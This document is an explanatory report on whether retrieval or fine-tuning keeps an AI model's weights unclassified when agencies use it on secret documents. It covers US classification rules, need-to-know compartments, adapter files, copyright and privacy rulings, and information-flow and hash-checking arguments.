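# Retrieval or Training: Which Keeps an AI Model's Weights Unclassified?

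## Two ways to give a model classified documents

Retrieval and fine-tuning are two ways to give a general-purpose AI model access to documents that were not in its original training data. With retrieval, software searches a document store each time a user asks a question and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. With fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on the documents, which changes the model. Companies usually compare the two on cost and answer quality. A government that wants to use a model on secret documents must also consider whether the model will contain those secrets. A model is a computer file, and if it contains secrets, it may need the same protection as the documents they came from.

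### Weights, context and the classified network

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends partly on the model's weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes these as the numerical parameters that determine what output a model gives for a particular input. Training sets their values. The 175 billion weights of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, fill about 350 gigabytes, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

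The next token also depends on the context, which is the text the model processes for one request. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides this text into standing instructions, information about the current situation (such as the earlier conversation) and the task itself. Each request has its own context but uses the same weights. Weights that the computer reads but does not change while the model runs are called frozen.

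Governments keep their most sensitive documents on air-gapped networks, which have no physical connection to the internet or to any less secure network. Data normally crosses the gap only when a person carries a disc or drive across, and the checks on material going out are much stricter than those on material coming in. To use a commercial model on such a network, staff carry a copy of its weights inside and load it onto a server, while the developer keeps its own copy outside. US agencies already use commercial models for classified work, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, September 2026) describes a Defense Department plan to change suppliers.

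A person with access to the network is not entitled to read everything on it. According to the *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, they need both a security clearance and a determination that they require the specific information for an authorized government function. Agencies therefore divide their secrets into compartments. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026, Fortune), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data-preparation company, says that an analyst who works on Iraq has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. Raymond says "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's AI assistant has absorbed all of an agency's reports.

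An invented example makes the two methods easier to compare. An air-gapped network holds 1,000 reports, 600 in a compartment called Orchard and 400 in one called Quarry. Fifty people have access to Orchard and thirty to Quarry, including eight with access to both. Report 212, in Orchard, records that the Alder valve sticks at 412 kelvin. An engineer with access to Orchard asks the AI system what temperature the valve sticks at.

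### Retrieval

Most of the processing in retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. In the form Weber describes as common today, software extracts the text of the reports and splits it into passages. A separate embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these lists in a searchable file called the embedding index. To enforce permissions later, it must also record which compartment each passage came from.

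When the engineer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and the search software finds the passages with the most similar lists. The software drops any passage that the engineer is not allowed to see. The rest, including the one from report 212, go into the context with the question, and the model uses them to generate the answer, 412 kelvin.

As Weber points out, the language model plays no part in this search. It only writes an answer from the material in its context. In newer designs, called agentic retrieval, the model decides what to look for and writes a search request. Ordinary software still runs the search and holds the credentials, so the permission check can stay outside the model.

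That check applies need-to-know to an AI system. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, ranks access control as the first line of defense and finds that most systems in practice grant access according to a user's role. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Microsoft, proposes a stricter rule in which the software checks the permissions of everyone involved in an exchange before any passage reaches the model. If the model is drafting an email, this includes the recipient. In the valve example, a Quarry analyst who asks the engineer's question gets no passage from report 212, and the model can only guess because its weights contain nothing about the valve either.

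Working through the context also creates a store of data that matters for security, the attention cache, which engineers usually call the KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the standard account of their use. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. Loosely speaking, when the answer has reached "sticks at", a large share should go to the "412" in the retrieved passage. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software keeps them in memory, in the cache, instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text.

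*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that removing the cache and recomputing everything from scratch produced exactly the same tokens, and concludes that the cache is a computational shortcut, not a store of information. An operator can therefore wipe the cache and lose only time. But the contents are not harmless while the cache exists. Its keys and values are computed from the text and the weights by fixed arithmetic, so a cache computed from a classified passage is a product of that passage.

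Systems called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, can also involve training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the term, connected a language model to an index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index was enough to update what the system could answer. But its method also fine-tuned the model. Most systems called RAG today leave the model unchanged. An agency that relies on frozen weights still has to make sure that nobody has trained the language model on the documents, or the embedding model, which has its own weights.

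### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts with the developer's weights and adjusts them repeatedly. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text from the reports, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the stretch is "The Alder valve sticks at" and the next token is "412". Before training on the reports, the model might give "412" a probability of 0.0001. The software measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is about 9.2. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next stretch. After several passes through the reports, the probability might be 0.6 and the error about 0.5.

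Hu and colleagues write the aim of the whole procedure as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here Φ stands for the weights, x for a prompt, y for the text that should follow it, and yₜ for the token at position t in that text. Training changes the weights from their original values Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. The engineer can then ask about the valve with no document store attached, and the model may well answer 412 kelvin from its weights.

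A second full set of weights takes a lot of storage, so engineers often train an adapter instead, a small file of additional weights. In LoRA, a type of adapter that Hu and colleagues introduced, training leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W₀ + BA. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have 98,304 entries. In the GPT-3 experiments, LoRA reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

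If the 1,000 reports average 2,000 words, their plain text comes to roughly 12 megabytes, which is less than the adapter's 35. The adapter's small size is therefore no evidence that the reports' contents are missing from it. B consists entirely of zeros when training starts, so the adapter has no effect at first, and any effect it has at the end is the result of training on the documents.

The operator can keep the adapter as a separate file, which leaves the base weights identical to the developer's, or merge the two by adding BA to W₀ and saving the sum as a new full-size weight file. Subtracting BA from the merged weights recovers the originals. An assurance that "the weights never changed" can therefore mislead, since it can be true of the base model even when the adapter has been trained on every report many times.

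Need-to-know is much harder to apply to a trained model than to retrieval. Weights have no labels showing which report influenced them, so a filter has no passage to remove. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model may go only to people permitted to read every document in its training set. A model trained on all 1,000 reports could then serve eight people, while one trained on Orchard alone could serve fifty and one trained on Quarry alone could serve thirty. To choose the training documents and the users, they search for sets of people and documents in which every person may read every document. Microsoft offers a first version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

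Another option is to train one adapter per compartment and load only those the user is entitled to. *AdapterSwap* (2024) tested this idea on public web pages, treating each website as a compartment. The Llama-2 model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 2.4 with the matching adapter available and 15.2 without it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a similar design, in which each access level has its own adapter and a small program selects one for each request according to the user's key. Both designs restore some control over access, but less precisely than retrieval does. Anyone allowed to use the Orchard adapter is using something trained on all 600 Orchard reports, whereas a search filter can allow or block each passage separately.

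### Where the valve fact is after one answer

Suppose the engineer asks the question once with each method, using a separately saved adapter for fine-tuning, and gets the right answer both times.

| File or memory | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Report 212 in the document store | Yes, as text | Yes, as text |
| Prepared copy of the report | Yes, as split passages | Yes, as a training file |
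| Embedding index | Yes, as a list of numbers, often stored beside the passage | No index |
| Base weights | No | No |
| Adapter | No adapter | Yes, in some form, spread over its numbers |
| Intermediate saves from training | None | Probably, in saved adapters and in the training software's running records |
| Context | Yes, as text | Only once the model has written the answer |
| Attention cache | Yes, from the passage and the answer | Yes, from the answer |
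| Answer on screen, and any log of it | Yes, as text | Yes, as text |

Full fine-tuning or merging would replace the adapter with a complete new weight file, and the fact would be in that.

Retrieval therefore leaves the fact in many places, and several are easy to overlook. Operators can routinely clear some of them. German reports that secure retrieval systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session, and if the deletion is thorough, only the reports, the passages and the index remain. Deleting a session does not change an adapter. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a report someone could recover from an adapter, an index or a cache, and the amount differs between them.

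### Three questions about release

Whether a method "keeps the weights unclassified" is three questions about what is releasable, meaning what can lawfully leave classified control. The questions concern different files and have different answers.

Under both methods, the developer's original model stays unclassified. Nothing staff do to a copy on an air-gapped network changes the file the developer kept, and the developer can keep selling it. An official who says that classified use has not affected a commercial model may mean only that the original is unchanged. That is true under either method, so a listener can't tell from it how the agency used its copy.

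The copy of the model that ran on the classified system could be taken back out, but the drive holding it has to stay. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a comparison with the original would confirm this. Under the storage media policy of the US signals intelligence agency (NSA, 2019), however, a drive permanently takes on the classification level of the most restrictive system it has been used in, whatever it stores. Optical discs used in a read-only drive are an exception. Unclassified data may leave a classified system on a new, unused drive if the person requesting the transfer has written authorization, and that person is responsible for making sure the classification is correct. There is seldom much reason to do this, because an identical file is already outside.

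Retrieval and fine-tuning both create new files from the documents. Retrieval's files, mainly the embedding index, are useful only alongside the documents and can stay with them. Fine-tuning produces a new version of the model, or an adapter for it, which an agency might want to move to another network or share with a contractor. Someone would first have to decide whether that file is classified. In the US system this is the job of a derivative classifier, a person trained to apply official guidance to individual items, who would have to judge billions of numbers with no readable text. If classified weights were released by mistake, the release would be hard to undo. NTIA notes that people who have downloaded published weights can pass them on by other means, and the developer cannot withdraw access.

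## What the classification rules say about a weight file

The United States has two legal systems for keeping information secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear secrets, chiefly Restricted Data, which includes the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, covers other national security secrets, such as intelligence sources and military plans. Neither mentions AI models, so a derivative classifier judging a weight file must work from general definitions. The most detailed definitions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), known as part 1045. The Department of Energy uses part 1045 to apply the Act across the government.

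These definitions did not change in the summer of 2026. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule due to take effect on July 13, would have made part 1045 expire after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but left an identical proposal pending. The online text of part 1045 for July 9 has a notice of recent changes, which probably refers to this episode. The definitions in the August 6 text of the Code of Federal Regulations match those from July and still refer to Executive Order 13526.

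### Contains or reveals

Part 1045 distinguishes information, which means facts, data or knowledge, from matter, which means physical documents and electronic data, stored or in transit, whatever their form. Classified matter is "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information." Suppose that the Orchard reports in the earlier example concern a nuclear weapon, and that an official guide classifies the Alder valve's sticking temperature as Secret Restricted Data. Report 212 is then classified matter because it contains that temperature, which is classified information. Anything else that contains or reveals the temperature is classified matter too.

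A weight file is clearly matter, since the definition doesn't require that a person be able to read it. Older versions of the regulation referred to "documents and material." The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that introduced the present wording, replaced that phrase with "classified matter" and dropped the definition of a document. The stated reason was consistency with other policies. Without the change, someone might have argued that billions of unreadable numbers are not a document.

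The regulation does not define "contains" or "reveals." In ordinary English, a file contains whatever is in it and reveals whatever a person can learn by using it. "Reveals" matters more for AI. If the fine-tuned model answers "412 kelvin" with no document store attached, people can argue about whether the number is in the weights, because nobody can point to it there, but it is much harder to deny that the weights reveal it.

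Weights can't be read without software, but that doesn't keep them unclassified, since a scanned report on a disc also needs software and is classified. Weights also need a question before they reveal anything, which is a better objection to classifying them, because some questions give the answer away. If the model produces "412" only after the user has typed it, the model has revealed nothing. But the question "At what temperature does the Alder valve stick?" contains no part of the secret, so a model that answers "412" has revealed it.

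The rules define a source document as existing classified matter whose classified information is "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form" in new matter. "Generated in new form" fairly describes what fine-tuning can do. But the definition requires that classified information end up in the new matter, so a file does not become classified simply because someone made it from classified documents. The page count of report 212, for example, comes from the report but would normally reveal none of its secrets. An adapter's origin is therefore a strong reason to suspect it, but the classifier still has to decide whether it contains or reveals anything classified.

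The tools for making that decision suit text. A classifier may rely on a source document only if it is portion-marked, meaning that each paragraph or section has its own classification label. These labels are optional for Restricted Data, and without them the classifier needs a classification guide, which lists which facts are classified and at what level. The classifier can read a report and check it against the guide, but for an adapter they would have to find out whether the model could disclose any of the listed facts in response to any question.

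### Secrets made by combining facts

Some information is classified only in combination. Part 1045 calls the first kind of combination association, in which two or more unclassified facts, joined in a specific way, make a classified statement. Suppose now that the temperature at which the Alder valve sticks is unclassified, and so is the fact that a certain weapon uses the valve. Together these facts describe a weakness in that weapon, and a classifier may classify any matter that joins them. Classified facts can also combine into something classified at a higher level than any of them.

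The other kind is compilation. A large collection of similar items may need to be classified, or classified at a higher level, because of how someone selected or arranged them or because the set is complete. A classifier may decide this alone only if a guide covers that compilation. Otherwise, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides for Restricted Data. Executive Order 13526 applies a similar rule to non-nuclear secrets when the collection reveals a relationship that the separate items do not.

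Both problems can also arise with retrieval. A search filter can confirm that a user may read each of two passages without detecting that the model has combined them into something more sensitive. The document store and its index are themselves compilations. But with retrieval, an association appears in a particular answer, which a person can read and classify. Fine-tuning puts the influence of all the documents into one file, and whoever classifies it has to consider every combination that the model might produce. A thousand reports make 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. A set of entirely unclassified reports could therefore produce an adapter that needs classification. An agency that trains only on unclassified documents has a much better case for releasing the result, but it still has to check whether the result needs classification.

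### The file's status before review

Under part 1045, anything that potentially contains Restricted Data must be protected at the highest level and category it might contain, and marked as a working paper, until someone reviews it. An adapter trained on the Orchard reports, and the intermediate copies that the training software saves, therefore need protection as at least Secret Restricted Data from the moment they are made. If the combined reports might justify Top Secret by compilation, the adapter needs protection at that level.

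A working paper needs a derivative classifier's review and final-document markings before it leaves the group that made it, when the organization files it permanently, or once 180 days have passed since it was created or last changed. Continued training would restart the 180 days, but a finished adapter would reach the limit even if it were used daily.

If the classifier finds that no guide covers the case, the question goes to the agency's Restricted Data management official and, if that person finds no guidance either, to the Office of Classification. The office's director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance already classifies the information. If it does not, the director must make a new determination and report the result within 90 days of receiving the question. In the meantime, the file must be protected as Secret Restricted Data at a minimum. Classifiers may decide only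 within their own fields of expertise, so a model trained on reports about metallurgy, electronics and explosives might need several classifiers.

An ordinary derivative classifier cannot approve the public release of matter that potentially contains Restricted Data. Approval must come from the director of the Office of Classification or an Energy Department official with delegated authority. Reviewers can remove the classified passages from a text and release the rest, but they cannot do this with a weight file because it has no labeled paragraphs to remove.

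The rules treat two kinds of doubt in opposite ways. If the director seriously doubts whether a new fact needs classification, the director must not classify it. Executive Order 13526 has the same principle. But if everyone agrees that a fact is classified and the doubt is about whether a particular file contains it, the file stays protected until someone settles the matter. Almost all the uncertainty about fine-tuned weights is of this second kind, so an agency has to show that an adapter contains no classified facts before releasing it, but needs no evidence to keep it classified.

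### Secrets outside the nuclear field

Most classified documents contain no nuclear secrets and fall under Executive Order 13526. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and only after an authorized official has decided that disclosure would damage national security. Its definition of derivative classification uses the same verbs as part 1045, including "generating in new form." People who create new documents from classified ones must carry the markings forward, and when the sources have different declassification dates, the new document takes the latest one.

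Under this rule, an adapter that reveals the contents of many reports would take the highest classification level and the latest declassification date among them. If 999 reports were due for declassification in 2030 and one in 2045, the adapter would stay classified until 2045.

A single report containing Restricted Data has a larger effect. Part 1045 rules out automatic declassification for Restricted Data, even when it is mixed with other secrets, so an adapter that contained some would stay classified until an authorized official decided to declassify it. An agency that intends to fine-tune therefore has good reason to search the training set for nuclear information first, since removing a document before training is much simpler than removing its influence from the weights afterward.

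### Contact with a classified system

The rules apply to storage devices as well as to the contents of files. Under the NSA storage policy described earlier, a drive takes on the classification level of the most restrictive system it has been used in, even if every file on it is public. A flash drive or disc that holds Restricted Data needs a label that alerts anyone who picks it up, as well as a warning for anyone who opens the files.

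Agencies distinguish clearing a storage device from sanitizing it. Clearing removes data well enough for the device to be reused at the same classification level. Sanitizing makes recovery infeasible and is required before the device can leave classified control. The NSA's Storage Device Sanitization and Destruction Manual (2020) requires staff to reduce solid-state drives, which usually hold the weights on a server, to particles about two millimeters across. Ordinary working memory, which loses its contents without power, only needs to be switched off and disconnected from any backup battery. Neither procedure determines whether the weights themselves are classified, since an agency might have to grind up a drive that held only a publicly available model.

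Part 1045 requires a review of output from a classified computer system that is marked for Restricted Data, unless the output is already a reviewed and properly marked final product or a properly marked working paper. The regulation refers readers to its list of definitions for the review procedure, apparently by mistake, because the procedure is in a different section. An unmodified copy of the weights taken off the system would presumably count as output, but a match with the developer's original would settle its review.

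A weight file can be controlled because of its contact with a classified system, its content, or both. An identical copy of a public model on a classified server is controlled only because of contact. If someone trained an adapter on leaked secret reports using an ordinary commercial server, the adapter would be classified because of its content, and the server would be contaminated. Fine-tuned weights on a classified network are controlled on both grounds, and moving them to a new drive removes only the contact ground.

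| File | Control because of content | Control because of contact | What release would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's original | None from the agency's documents | None | Nothing |
| Identical copy on a classified machine | None from the agency's documents | Yes | Proof that it matches the original, and an authorized transfer to new media |
| Fine-tuned weights | Presumed until review | Yes | A finding that they neither contain nor reveal secrets |
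| Adapter | Presumed until review | Yes | The same finding, made for the adapter together with its base model |
| Embedding index | Certain if it stores secret passages, otherwise presumed | Yes | The same finding, for the number lists and any stored text or labels |
| Answer | Depends on what it states | Yes | Ordinary review by someone who can read it |

The adapter does nothing without the base model, which would be a reasonable argument for releasing it if the base model were secret. When anyone can download or buy the base model, an adversary who has the adapter can use both.

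An index that includes classified passages as text is clearly classified. If an operator removes the text, the status of the remaining lists depends on how much of a passage someone can reconstruct from them. This uncertainty matters little to an agency because the index can stay with the documents.

Answers are the only product of either method that existing reviewers can handle in the usual way. An answer of "412 kelvin" is classified, but one that gives the valve's color may not be. A system that produces thousands of answers a day could overwhelm the reviewers, but review can wait as long as the answers stay on the classified network under suitable markings. With retrieval, therefore, nearly all the classification work is on text.

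### No public rule that a model inherits its data's level

No public US rule appears to state as a general principle that a model trained on Secret documents is itself Secret, and the documents most likely to contain such a rule do not contain one. Engineers and officials often assume it, and it is a sound working assumption because the protection that applies before review leads to the same result.

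The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to a rule on classifying model weights. It requires staff to respect the markings on any data they use to train a model, prompt it or create output with it. Controls on who may use or fine-tune a model must match the sensitivity of the data. Staff who are unsure whether something is classified must ask a derivative classifier or another classification specialist before putting it into a model. These rules govern how data is handled, and the policy has no rule for classifying the trained model. It also exempts generative AI used as part of a national security system, the legal category that includes systems for classified information.

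The exempt systems fall under a separate policy that the president ordered in June 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the government's budget office 90 days, until September 3, to issue rules on how national security systems may use AI. A classified annex was due by the same date. The committee sets security standards for national security systems. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reports that a presidential policy, also in June, re-established the committee and made the NSA's director the national manager for those systems. The memorandum does not address the classification of weights. If the government has adopted an inheritance rule, it may be in the annex or in a nonpublic classification guide.

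The same memorandum makes the gap a bigger problem. It ordered defense, intelligence and energy officials to begin exchanges of AI data and models within 120 days, accessible from multiple enclaves, which are separately protected parts of the government's networks. Anyone who puts a fine-tuned model into such an exchange needs to know its classification level and who may use it. Unmodified models with retrieval would be much easier to share, since each enclave could connect the same weights to its own documents.

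A formal rule that a model inherits the classification of its training data would be simple. Nobody would have to test a model to classify it, and nobody could release one because of a careless test. The rule would also classify some models that reveal nothing, such as a small model trained on secret reports only to sort them by language. It would depart from Part 1045, which bases the classification of matter on what the matter contains or reveals. The two approaches will rarely give different results for large language models fine-tuned to answer questions about secret documents. Differences are more likely for small classifiers, embedding models and adapters that teach only a style of writing.

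### Restricted Data without secret documents

The assumption so far, that a commercial model trained on public text is unclassified when it arrives, is safe for most secrets because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that belongs to the government or is under its control. The assumption may not hold for Restricted Data, whose definition covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. The definition does not require the data to come from the government.

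Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson explain it through the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive*. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it presented together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The court issued a preliminary injunction that blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson also describe John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The government classified his work.

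Training a language model on much of the internet is similar to what Morland did, but on a far larger scale and without the intention. The model could hold Restricted Data through association, where public facts combine into a secret statement, or through copying, because public text sometimes contains material that is still classified. Under part 1045, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so a leaked design on a website remains Restricted Data, and a model that learned it from the website may contain Restricted Data.

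Zhang and Henderson argue that an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, might be born secret if people can extract nuclear secrets from it. If the developer keeps the weights and filters the model's outputs, they suggest that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. This distinction makes practical sense because a filter can prevent harm, but it fits the regulation poorly. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" secrets, and a filter on the developer's server does not change what the weight file contains. The filter also has no effect on a classified network, where the agency holds its own copy of the weights and may run it without the filter.

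The doctrine is also less automatic than its name suggests. If private people generate information outside any government contract, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify it as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must then announce it in the Federal Register without giving details. To be classified, new information must also pose an undue risk to security. One factor in judging that risk is whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish. Basic physics, chemistry and engineering are presumptively unclassified, as are general descriptions of how nuclear material production works, while detailed weapon designs are presumptively Restricted Data.

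On balance, a commercial base model is unclassified in practice because no one with the authority has declared otherwise. This doesn't establish that the model contains no Restricted Data, and a developer would struggle to get confirmation of that. People with access to nuclear secrets must not confirm whether something in public literature is classified or technically accurate, because confirmation could do more damage than the original publication. An expert who informally told a developer that a model's answer was right could be breaking this rule.

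This limits what retrieval can achieve. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so any Restricted Data already in the base model stays there. It also affects answers that draw on no secret document. A new document needs review if someone with access to nuclear secrets includes material from public literature that might be Restricted Data. An agency therefore cannot assume that an answer about weapon physics is unclassified merely because the search returned nothing.

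### How courts and privacy regulators have handled the same question

Courts in other areas of law have already had to decide whether a model's weights contain its training data. In November 2025, two courts gave apparently opposite answers within a week.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a picture agency sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion in the High Court in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training, which had taken place outside the United Kingdom. In the rest of its main copyright claim, it argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Its reason was that making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright, not that the weights contained its pictures. On November 4 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible electronic file could be an infringing copy, but held that these weights were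 not one because they did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had. Getty obtained permission to appeal the following month.

The Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v OpenAI*, a dispute over the lyrics of nine songs, on November 11. GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany. Simple prompts led OpenAI's chatbot to produce much of the lyrics, and the court considered the matches too long and complex to be chance. It held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that memorized lyrics in the weights count as copies under copyright law, even if they exist only as probability values spread over many parameters. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

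The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The London court heard no claim that the weights contained particular works, while the Munich court had lyrics that the model had output. Neither court treated training alone as enough. This supports the reading of part 1045 above, in which a weight file's origin is a reason to ask whether it is classified, but the answer depends on evidence about the file itself. The Munich court's reasoning is more relevant to a fine-tuned model, because the operator wants the model to reproduce what is in the documents.

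Copyright is an imperfect guide, however, because it protects wording, while classification protects facts. A model that outputs "the Alder valve jams at about 139 degrees Celsius" reveals the secret even if it copies no sentence from report 212. Weights could therefore contain no copies in the copyright sense and still hold a great deal of classified information.

Privacy law is a closer comparison, since it also protects personal data whatever the wording. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and asked regulators to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data from it directly and of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators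 must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

A classifier could borrow much of this test. It covers attacks on the file as well as ordinary questions, and it requires the developer to document why the risk is low. The hard part would be accounting for the attackers, which for nuclear secrets include foreign intelligence services with a copy of the weights, expert staff and years to work on them. Part 1045 also has no equivalent of "insignificant," so a classifier who asked an adapter 10,000 questions and never saw the valve's temperature would have no official figure for how many failed attempts are enough.

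## Why reading leaves weights unchanged and training does not

A classifier who asks an adapter 10,000 questions learns only what those questions reveal. If the weights stayed frozen, the classifier can tell whether they absorbed classified information by working out where information can travel, without asking any questions. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

### The information-flow argument

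Let W stand for the weights, D for the documents and q for a user's question. In a retrieval system, the search software selects passages R(D, q) and the model computes

$$\text{answer} = f(W,\, q,\, R(D, q))$$

The model's answer depends on both the weights and the documents. Calculating the answer doesn't change the weights, so they are the same after a million questions as they were before the first. Any information the weights file holds about the documents was there before the agency connected the documents to the model.

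Two networks could be identical except that report 212 gives the valve's sticking temperature as 412 kelvin on one and 431 on the other. If users ask both systems the same questions, the answers, caches and logs will differ, but the two weight files will match bit for bit, so someone who has only a weight file cannot tell which network it came from. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) applies a test of this form, called non-interference, to a model's outputs. If two training sets are identical in everything a user may read, the model must give that user the same answers with the same probabilities, whichever set it was trained on.

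*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) extends the test to whole systems. If a system uses only documents that the user is allowed to read, the other documents cannot affect the answer, so even a user who attacks the system learns nothing about them.

Training fails the test when someone applies it to the weight file. A single training step is

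$$W' = W - \eta \nabla L(W; D)$$

Here L is the model's error on the documents, ∇L (the gradient) lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The documents appear on the right-hand side, so the new weights W′ depend on them.

A toy model illustrates this dependence. It has one adjustable score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way. The gradient for the correct token is its probability minus one, and the gradient for any other token is its probability. Suppose "412" and "431" both start at a probability of 0.0001, and η is 0.1. One step on report 212 raises the score for "412" by 0.09999 and lowers the score for "431" by 0.00001. On the other network, the two changes are swapped. Anyone with the weights from before and after the step can subtract one from the other and learn the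 temperature.

In a real model, each weight affects many tokens and thousands of training steps change the same weights, so nobody can read off the temperature this way. The equation shows that the documents affected the weights, but not that anyone can recover the documents from them. An agency that trains on its documents has to run experiments to measure how much an attacker could recover by other means. If it keeps the weights frozen, it doesn't need those experiments, because it can prove that its documents added no secrets to the weights.

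Tiwari and colleagues say information flow through trained weights is hard to control or track, and describe retrieval as a way to avoid the problem. For cases that need training, they propose a separate small module for each security domain, much like one adapter per compartment. They add that the program that chooses between modules must follow the same rule, because if it learned from every domain's data, its choices could reveal information from one domain to users of another.

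The argument also covers files made from the weights. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that processing a result without going back to the data cannot add information about the data. An agency can therefore compress or reformat frozen weights without adding anything from its documents. But compressing an adapter, merging it into the base model or training a new model on its answers may pass on much of what the adapter learned from the reports.

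All of this assumes that the system only reads the weights. Some research compares the effect of context to a temporary change in the weights, but the stored file does not change.

### Checking a copy with a hash

An agency can check that a particular copy has stayed unchanged by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit digests and is specified in the US government's *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015). According to NIST, which issued the standard, any change to the input will very probably produce a different digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible.

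The agency records the digest of the developer's file before carrying a copy onto the classified network. Later, staff compute the digest of the copy and compare it with the recorded one. A match means, for practical purposes, that every bit is the same. The original digest has to come from outside the classified network, because a digest computed after someone had altered the file would match the altered file. Staff should compute the later digest on a machine they trust, since compromised software could display the expected number.

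A match covers only the file the function read, not other files on the drive, deleted data that someone could recover, or an adapter in another folder. It also doesn't show that the copy was clean at the start. If the developer's model had learned a leaked weapon design from a website, every faithful copy would contain the design and pass the check.

A mismatch also does not prove that the weights contain secrets. Engineers often round weights to fewer digits so that a model fits on smaller hardware, and this changes the digest. If the rounding follows a fixed procedure, staff can repeat it outside on the developer's original and compare the results. But some methods use sample text to decide how to round. If an engineer used the Orchard reports as the sample, the rounded weights would depend on those reports, even though nobody had trained the model.

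### Leakage through choices and feedback

Some information can leave a classified network even when every digest matches. Suppose an agency tests eight commercial models on questions about the Orchard reports and then openly buys the one with the best score. The choice depends on the reports, and outsiders can see it. With eight possible outcomes, it conveys at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The choice reaches that maximum only if outsiders thought all eight models equally likely to win. If they were already 90 percent sure of the winner and thought the other seven equally unlikely, it conveys about 0.75 bits on average.

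Three bits is a limit on the average, and an unexpected outcome can convey more. Dwork and colleagues give a bound for individual outcomes, which they developed to study what happens when statisticians reuse the same test data. With eight possible outcomes, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the announcement makes no particular version of the documents more than 800 times as likely as before.

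Which model scores best is only a few bits of information, and would normally reveal almost nothing about a valve. Those bits matter when the secret has few possible values or someone has rigged the test. If outsiders knew that the valve sticks at one of eight temperatures, an insider could arrange for each temperature to produce a different winner, and the purchase would reveal the temperature. Leaks can also happen by accident. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) concludes that the choice of a training setting can leak little data, but constructs a case in which the best setting reveals whether the data contained outliers.

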